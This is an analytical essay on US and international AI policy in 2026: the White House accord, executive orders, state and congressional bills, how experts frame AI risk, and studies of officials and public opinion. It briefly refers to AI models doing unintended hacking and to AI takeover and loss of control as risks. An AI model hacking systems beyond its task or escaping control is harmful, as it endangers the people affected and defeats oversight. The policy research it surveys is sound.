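The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. It could still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

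Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no duties on companies, but it shows how little control experts have over their own vocabulary, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used "superintelligence" to name a danger and Trump adopted it as praise.

In October he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told laboratories to report incidents. It met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders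 can at least check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

### What binds anyone

| Act | Main frame | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Order on early access, June 2026 | Misuse-security, with race | Federal agencies |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Humanity, weakly | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Misuse-security, with some concern about control | Nobody in law |
| Order on the term "super intelligence", September 2026 | Mostly race | Federal agencies, in their choice of words |
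| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Race, with incident reporting | Companies, through a voluntary accord |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Misuse-security and loss of control | Developers of the most powerful models |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Misuse-security and loss of control | Developers of the most powerful models |

The American rules that bind AI developers came from the states and predate the incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

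Federal policy was stricter in 2023, when the evidence was much weaker, than in 2026. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their most powerful models, while President Trump's 2026 order asked developers to take part voluntarily. This suggests that demonstrated harm is not the main factor in how strict a government is.

Congress may yet change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

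The draft SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. The evaluator provision resembles Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which suggests some influence but doesn't prove it.

None of the three had passed by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 usually needed to end debate. They would also have to get a bill past Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

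### The race frame survived

Four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump told the executives at the signing of the accord on safeguards, which he was signing himself, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and said there would probably be no second place. He was claiming that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which is the assumption that makes restraint look foolish in the game models.

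Trump's new institutions have the same double purpose. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that he created the Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the Justice Department announced its own task force in November to fight misuse by foreign states and criminals and to protect American leadership.

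Some legislators who want more safety rules speak in similar terms. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Meanwhile, a scandal over Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent increased support in both parties for tighter chip controls. The incidents gave politicians a second fear, alongside China, and they could act on both at once as long as the safeguards didn't slow AI development much.

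### Four explanations

Fear of cyberattack explains the June order best. Nearly everything in it concerns computer security, and a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help. TechTarget argues that "it took a cybersecurity scare" to produce the order. Existing security agencies know how to handle software flaws, but no part of government is obviously responsible for job losses or concentrated power.

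TechTarget contrasts this with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for each of five groups of risks, even if governments and companies took better precautions. The five included weapons and cyberattacks, but also inequality and unemployment.

The incidents explain what happened in the autumn better than they explain the order Trump signed in June, because the Hugging Face break-in came after he signed it. They plausibly account for the accord's clause on unintended hacking and the demand that laboratories report incidents, but they don't explain why both measures are so weak.

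Access to Trump seems to have counted for more than the force of a warning. Warnings from company leaders are striking because they seem to go against the companies' interests. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But Trump rejected guardrails within days of Amodei's essay, then signed a milder text that Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted. Sacks, a venture capitalist who no longer held a government post, also got results in May by calling Trump directly.

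Employees may be more credible, since they have less to gain from regulation that suits their employers. Current and recently departed laboratory staff testified before New York's city council in October. So far, little evidence links such testimony to a federal decision.

Public opinion is the explanation that best fits the December bills. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and the strongest bills appeared within about a month. However, the question combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity costs or noise. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Voters may therefore have given politicians a reason to regulate AI without sharing the experts' main fear.

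These explanations also depend on one another. Voters heard about the incidents, and executives could point to them when they asked for a slower pace. The order of the year's events suggests that a cyber scare got the White House's attention, the break-ins broadened its concern, and the industry's access kept the response voluntary. Evidence from one year in one country can't confirm this, and a different president might have reacted differently to the same events.

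### Briefing legislators one at a time

Some campaigners got legislators' attention without waiting for an incident. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began meeting privately with British parliamentarians in late 2024. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 of them and that many knew little about the subject. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

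ControlAI opens its campaign statement with the 2023 warning about extinction, then describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise to legislate. This adds a security concern and a specific request to the humanity frame of the 2023 statement. The briefings came before Mythos and the break-ins, so those incidents can't explain this support.

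The briefings had less effect than the number of supporters suggests, because legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message, and signing a statement is easy. The campaign has attracted attention but has had little success in changing the law. In September 2026 the British government's update on its AI plans still listed no bill on the most powerful models.

### Whether alarm led to violence

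Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his bag that listed the names and home addresses of AI executives, and that he had written online about extinction from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in a public chat run by the campaign group PauseAI.

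PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

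Alarm about AI could lead to violence, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence would save lives. Transformer partly blames the lack of a broad movement that could have turned such fear into political action.

But Transformer also gives reasons to doubt that talk of catastrophe reliably radicalises people. Decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might then expect. The comparison is imperfect, because thousands of companies share the blame for climate change, while a frightened person can blame AI on a handful of famous men. A better reason for doubt is that people also attack executives for other motives. In December 2024 a gunman killed the head of an American health insurer, and many people online treated the suspect as a hero.

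The suspect's messages to PauseAI also complicate Transformer's suggestion, since he had already found an organised group that campaigned peacefully. Extinction warnings may well have influenced him, but one case can't show how often they have this effect. The attack could still have made officials less willing to listen to campaigners. Any such effect is hard to detect in Washington, where officials spent the following weeks drafting the order on early access to AI models.

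## What official texts and interviews with officials reveal

Trump's June 2026 order on early access mixes the misuse-security frame with the race frame. Some researchers study such documents systematically by labeling passages with codes such as "regulation" or "adversary", then looking at which codes are common and which appear together. A few researchers have interviewed officials instead.

### Adversaries and risks in American documents

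Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 texts from American government bodies, technical experts and news outlets. They used 30 codes, which they based on securitization theory and expanded after a first reading. They wanted to separate threat language from risk language, the distinction Corry drew for climate change.

Official US documents differ sharply in how much they emphasize regulation and militarization. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" accounts for 20.3% of the codings and "militarization" for 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, the figures are 3.3% and 10.7%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in that report. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators, "militarization" accounts for 43.7%.

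They think an institution's job explains much of the difference, because a national security commission is supposed to look for enemies. They also suggest the president matters, since most of the threat language dates from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's. But they call this second explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies mostly used risk language.

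Their sample can't separate the two explanations because the commission's report and Biden's order come from different institutions, presidencies and years. A document's subject also affects its score. The Congressional Research Service report has "National Security" in its title, so it would discuss the armed forces at length even if its author opposed military AI.

Most of the expert texts in the sample use the humanity frame, with Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" as the main exception. The choice of texts makes this result likely, since three of them are statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose members meet because they fear a catastrophe. If the sample had included OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, which mentions China 30-odd times, the expert texts would have sounded more like the government's.

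Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that describing AI risk as a threat to one country can sometimes protect everyone. A government that fears an attack on its own country with AI-designed germs might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make other countries safer. They think the threat a government names and the measure it chooses matter more than whom it says it is protecting. This sensibly corrects the idea that national-security language always backfires. Their broader conclusion, that risk language leads to better policy than threat language, is a judgement their study can't test, because they coded words and not policy outcomes. They both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study.

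### Similar promises in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared 11 American, 11 Chinese and nine EU documents from 2015 to 2023. They coded how each document describes the relationship between people and AI, and what future it promises.

The official EU, Chinese and American documents studied share three ideas: AI will meet people's needs, its risks are manageable, and it can strengthen a country's armed forces and its position in the world. They differ mostly on how to manage the risks. EU documents stress human oversight, Chinese ones stress fixing technical flaws, and American ones stress testing and making AI decisions understandable to users. Schmid and colleagues argue that such documents also reassure the governments that publish them by confirming their self-image as providers of security.

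These results are a useful check on histories that focus on alarm. A government that describes AI's risks as technical problems that need more research has little reason to stop building AI. Experts who warn of extinction therefore contradict a reassuring account that all three governments have published repeatedly.

The sample has two weaknesses, however. First, it ends in 2023, before China published its AI Safety Governance Framework and a Five-Year Plan with far more about safety, so the finding that Chinese documents contain relatively little about risk may be out of date. Second, experts wrote some of the documents that the study treats as statements of a government's views, so an idea's presence in them doesn't show that any minister accepted it. Many of the Chinese quotations come from a report by an institute at Tsinghua University, the EU's ethics guidelines came from an expert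 group, and much of the American material comes from the commission that Eric Schmidt chaired.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, started with the people who try to influence governments. They chose one text from each of three camps:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants an international "off switch" for its development.
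- Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" treats technology and free markets as the source of nearly all progress and regulation as an obstacle.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms, wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and to be able to refuse it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare what each text says about the future, society, science and human choice. They conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes.

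This uses the word "deterministic" too loosely. Any warning is a claim that something bad will happen unless people act, and DAIR explicitly says that people can decide not to build a technology. The comparison is more useful for showing whom each camp trusts to act: MIRI trusts governments working together, Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs, and DAIR trusts affected communities. It covers only one text from each camp, so it can't show how typical these views are.

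Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the same determinism in official policy. They see it in the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, which they think treats more computing power as more danger. They admit that it is "unclear" how such ideas reach policymakers, and recommend interviewing them. Journalists had already found part of the answer for Biden's order, since RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed to it. Officials may also have liked the threshold simply because computing power can be measured.

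### How coders' choices affect the results

In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, Jakaria (2025) chose 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 to balance optimistic, critical and regulatory views, and coded them for three ways of presenting AI: as an opportunity, as a risk and as something to control. The study found all three, but the selection and coding made that almost certain. It is a reasonable summary of the arguments, but it can't show which is most common or which governments prefer.

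The categories researchers use to code official texts affect what they find. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* examines how 49 policy documents present governance as a way to settle public disputes about AI. One complaint it finds in the documents is that a few large companies dominate the field. A researcher who coded only for adversaries, risks and regulation could easily miss it.

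Two teams can also read the same document differently without either being wrong. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Trump's 2019 executive order on AI expresses concern with protecting an American advantage, while Schmid and colleagues group it with documents that present AI as useful and manageable. The teams coded for different things, and a government can hold both views.

Sometimes coders disagree about which category applies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 extinction statement as threat language, but another coder could class it as risk language because of its vocabulary. Coding a report of several hundred pages involves many more such choices than coding this one-sentence statement.

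Researchers can measure this problem by having two people code the same documents separately and reporting how often they agree. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give no such figure. Schmid and colleagues gave each of their two coders half the documents, so the coders could discuss difficult cases but not calculate how often they would have agreed. Percentages also depend on the list of codes. If the coders of Biden's order had split "regulation" into testing, reporting and licensing, perhaps no single code would have stood out. Small differences between documents therefore mean little, though the gap between Biden's order and the commission's report is probably too large for coding choices alone to explain.

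### What officials said

The most detailed interviews predate ChatGPT. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and civil society. All worked on AI or biotechnology policy, though not all on catastrophic risk. Nathan and Hyams found them through trusted contacts and further introductions, and don't claim that such a small group represents policymakers in general.

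Many interviewees thought governments were badly prepared for a catastrophe and would act only after a disaster. One interviewee who had written AI policy did not know how the world would respond to a big international crisis involving AI.

They gave several reasons for inaction. Health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not come. Staff at international bodies respond to the wishes of member states, the daily news and competition from rival agencies. Governments put their own citizens first, and a country that regulates alone may drive companies elsewhere. One former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about the next thing.

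Several interviewees also steered the conversation away from distant threats and towards something they could do soon, usually by expanding an existing practice. A leading AI policymaker said it was hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Another interviewee gave the example of a health official who asks the treasury for money for "preparedness". Treasury officials ask what the word means and what return the spending will bring, and there is no standard answer.

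Advice is therefore most useful to these officials when it is specific, fits an existing programme and uses the language of the department that has to pay. It also helps more when it arrives early. One interviewee with United Nations experience said that experts can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, but that a small change in how people describe a new subject can redirect a lot of money. *The global governance of … what exactly?* (Schopmans, 2026) makes a related argument about AI, that experts of many kinds competed to define it and in doing so helped turn it into a subject for global governance.

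The interviewees disagreed about the language of catastrophe. One said that it "scares" senior leaders and suggested talking about "tail end risk mitigation" instead. This person had tried to alert decision-makers to the dangers of AGI, so the remark is an advocate's impression of how leaders react. Another hoped that within a few years he could tell a general that he worked on existential risk without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams think familiar terms may work better inside government, while talk of catastrophe may help build the public support needed for changes that powerful interests would resist.

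More recent interviews suggest that officials still prefer familiar tools. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) identifies themes that include splitting a large problem among several bodies, reusing existing procedures and definitions, and comparing AI to other technologies. Officials also pick up information outside formal political settings, which leaves little trace in documents. Another theme is that AI adoption is already under way and hard to stop, whatever the state does. An official who believes this will probably see a proposed halt as unrealistic, however frightening the warning. However, a list of themes doesn't show how many people held each view.

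### What a shared phrase can't show

One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, who works to influence legislators, described helping a senior aide to a member of Congress change a directive. The aide had become convinced that one part of catastrophic risk deserved more attention, and they made a small change to the wording so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research on the subject. The interviewee said the member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

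The expert's phrase entered that directive and had a practical effect, but the member behind it didn't believe the expert's warning. A researcher who later found the phrase there would naturally conclude that the member did.

The directive would read the same if the aide had thought of the phrase alone or copied it from another bill. The only evidence of where the phrase came from is the interview, and the interviewee may have exaggerated his own part.

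Experts can also take their words from governments. *Co-shaping an ecosystem for responsible AI* (Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki, 2022) compares EU documents with interviews with people who work on responsible AI. Some interviewees repeated the EU's official expectations, others translated or extended them, and others questioned them. If an expert and an official use the same phrase, a researcher has to find out who used it first, and even then both may have taken it from somebody else.

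### Where the documents and the decisions disagree

The documents support a pattern from the history of AI policy in which experts often warn about humanity while governments worry about the nation. The interviews also fit what happened in Britain in 2023, when Rishi Sunak quoted a warning about extinction and then chose a testing institute he could set up without a new law, much as an official looking for an achievable next step would.

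Biden's order uses the language of managed risk, but it gives a misleading picture of his administration if read alone. A year earlier, the same administration had imposed export controls that cut China off from advanced chips, and according to Axios, its senior officials spoke privately of beating China. They may have used risk language for rules on American companies and race language for foreign policy. A researcher who coded the export controls instead of the order would have reached a very different conclusion about how the administration viewed AI.

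Official texts can also make policies look more alike than they are. Of the three governments that Schmid and colleagues compared, only the EU passed a comprehensive AI law. Comparing documents from before and after an event, as Cheung did for Britain, is more informative, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for the change.

The American record also fits poorly with the interviewees' belief that governments act only after a disaster, since federal rules were stricter in 2023 than after the break-ins of 2026. The wording of Trump's June order may be a poor guide to how officials used it, if CNBC's unnamed sources were right that the administration soon began choosing who could use new models.

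## Experiments on legislators and the public

Experiments can test what an official would have done after hearing a different warning, which documents and interviews can't show. But researchers have rarely run them on politicians, and most of the evidence comes from members of the public who answered questions online.

### Emails to every state legislator

The largest experiment on politicians took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all 7,300 or so state legislators in the United States. The emails offered material on AI policy and an invitation to a webinar.

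In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) randomly varied the content and emphasis of emails. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, only some background on the think tank. It also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

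An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison emails and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition among both Republicans and Democrats.

The race frame and the present-harms frame therefore attracted about equal attention, though nobody tested a warning about extinction. This similarity counts against the idea that politicians will listen to any message that mentions China, but state legislators don't make foreign policy, and members of Congress might respond differently.

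A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the experiment didn't track what legislators later did with bills. Clicking takes little effort, an aide may have done it, and people sometimes open a story because they disagree with it. The percentages are relative to the comparison group. If 100 offices in that group had clicked, about 134 in an equally large group would have clicked on a story, and the rest would still have ignored it.

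Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The result for states without AI legislation fits Haas's view that officials look for advice when a subject is new to them. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the staffing result as a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need information, some of which meet for only a month a year, are the hardest to reach.

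These results may be out of date if AI is becoming a partisan issue, because Republicans and Democrats may no longer respond alike to the same story. Schiff examines whether this is happening in *How new issues become polarized*, drawing on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

Other researchers have measured something closer to a decision, though not about AI. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators in a Southern state. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four at random to see whether the information changed their position. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented local and state policymakers with established research findings in a survey. Their views moved towards the evidence even when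 it challenged their party's usual position.

Both studies suggest that politicians listen to experts, at least on ordinary state business. Legislators can check a claim about a state programme against experience elsewhere, but they can't check a forecast about superintelligence that way.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms. In a well-known 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* asked people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

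*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets the complaint out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that extinction talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about future systems.

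The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The analysis finds little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the year he vetoed SB 1047. Hearing about extinction may also make people more worried about AI in general, so attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. The analysis does accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

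One of the paper's seven writers works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk. The paper's claim that no evidence shows extinction talk increases investment is also too strong, since fear of dangerous AI was part of the reason Altman and Musk founded OpenAI. Extinction talk could also distract in ways the four effects don't cover, for instance by taking up a minister's time.

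Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

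People then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. "Uncertain" marks results that could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many hypotheses they tested.

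| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

Only the 0.42 drop supports the complaint. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and it didn't reappear in the larger experiment a month later. In that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

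This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. But the complaint is mostly about officials' attention, money and parliamentary time, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure. Even if people rate both dangers as equally serious, a legislature has to divide its time between them. The participants also answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

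Schumer's forums and Biden's order in 2023 dealt mostly with subjects other than extinction, which is some evidence that warnings about extinction did not distract officials from other harms. Britain's AI institute gave up work on bias in 2025, which looks more like distraction, but it did so as it turned towards security, when extinction had already fallen out of favour with ministers. A proper test would compare the hearings, grants and staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after May 2023.

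Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, also found that people can hold both worries. They asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging if they happened, and the voters rated AI risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between near-term and long-term risks, so these results don't nullify the debate over them, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think they effectively do. The researchers may be unusual, since only 120 of the 8,000 emailed agreed to take part.

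### Which warnings people say would make them act

Even if extinction warnings don't reduce concern about other harms, they may be poor at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

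Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for two nonprofits and a campaign agency, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to pressure politicians to regulate AI. They also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their result goes against the message that persuaded them. That makes the result more believable, although they had already planned to recommend everyday concerns.

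The test has other limits:

- Forced choices show only how messages compare. The weakest might still persuade people better than no message at all.
- Three messages are few for a theme. A single unpopular one, about an AI therapist, pulled down the whole average for mental health.
- The paper's summary says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.
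- Nobody had to sign or write anything. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and less willing to listen. This explanation is doubtful. Many Labs 4, a large project that repeated a classic experiment on the theory, failed to reproduce the effect. The theory also fits the message test badly, because the theme of AI and children did well even though people thought of teenagers' suicides when they discussed it. Their explanation that people respond to dangers they can picture happening to their own family is more convincing.

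A campaign about jobs and children could still fail to reduce the risk of extinction. Voters who worry about how chatbots affect teenagers will probably ask for age limits and rules for chatbot companies, while AI labs keep training stronger models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that making AI a bigger political issue will create demand for broader rules, which may happen, but their test can't show whether it will.

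People may also respond differently when they hear the whole case for extinction risk instead of one sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

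There was no control group, and people who spend an evening on this subject are already unusually concerned. Even so, newcomers didn't recoil from a message about death, although terror management theory predicts that they would.

### Fear, and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. They have often found that people who feel threatened tend to act if they know an effective response, while people who feel helpless may cope with their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), a review of this research, found that such messages usually work, and work better when they tell people what they can do. It identified no circumstances in which they backfired.

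That is encouraging for people who warn about AI, but health campaigns have an easier task because people can act on them alone, for example by quitting smoking. No one can single-handedly stop a superintelligence project or prevent the disasters described in cyber-doom warnings. The most useful thing a citizen can do about either threat is probably political, so the effect of these warnings depends on whether people believe that political action works.

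Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, ran an online experiment on climate change with about 6,000 people. Some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. This raised their belief that government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ). Others watched a short fictional story about climate campaigners, loosely presented as the background to the law, and their belief rose by 0.5 standard deviations. The story also raised information-gathering about climate marches by 54% and donations to lobbying groups by 19%.

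Donations are better evidence than stated intentions, because people gave up money. The story also had characters and a plot, so the effect can't be attributed only to giving people something to do. But the result suggests that an account of how campaigners won may help more than another description of the danger. AI campaigners have fewer victories to describe, and the September 2026 accord is unlikely to inspire anyone.

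### War language and the race with China

Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, claims that advocates for safer AI accidentally push the public towards seeing AI as a race. In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), he sorted 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in Britain, the EU and the United States by metaphor. Companies consistently described AI as a race. Advocates and academics often used the language of war, such as threats, battles and front lines, but didn't agree on an enemy or say what victory would look like.

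Stone argues that people who hear such language look for an enemy bad enough to justify a war. Technology companies don't seem evil enough, and AI is too abstract, so people settle on a foreign state such as China. This makes the companies' request to support a national champion sound reasonable.

This is plausible, but Stone's method can't show that it happens. His evidence on the public comes from social media comments, whose writers may have feared China before they heard any advocate. He infers the effect of war language from what each group says, because he didn't show war language to some people and other language to the rest.

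Stone also describes an experiment in which newspaper reports compared crime to either a beast or a virus. Readers preferred more police and prisons when crime was called a beast, and social reform when it was called a virus. The experiment shows how his claim could be tested, though later attempts to replicate it have had mixed results.

The most direct experiment on the race frame is from 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that all the American participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

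- A national security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its own advantages. Only Musk's warning clearly lowered agreement with military investment, by 27%. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation.

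The weak effect of the official's article doesn't prove that the race frame is harmless. The comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment tested only the effect of more race talk. Musk's and Hawking's articles differed in both speaker and wording, so we can't tell why only one worked. GovAI found that people saw almost no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China, except after reading Musk's article. GovAI recommends explaining that trade-off, which, judging by the game models, is the hard part of the decision.

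Polls since then show that answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions a trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, but the question mentioned no downside to leading. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and musicians, who had an interest in the answer because they want AI companies to respect copyright.

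Views also differ by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for the United States to lead in AI. The president's constant talk about the AI race may have persuaded his voters, or it may repeat what they already believed.

The race frame can also hurt Americans who have nothing to do with China's military. In an experiment by Ralston, Americans who read about China's military rise scored slightly higher (4%) on a scale of resentment towards Asian Americans than those who had not.

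Support for international AI regulation is weakest in China and the United States, where it would matter most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed several countries and found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. People who thought AI was risky wanted more emphasis on safety over innovation, but this correlation doesn't show that making people more afraid of AI would change their views.

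### From citizens to ministers

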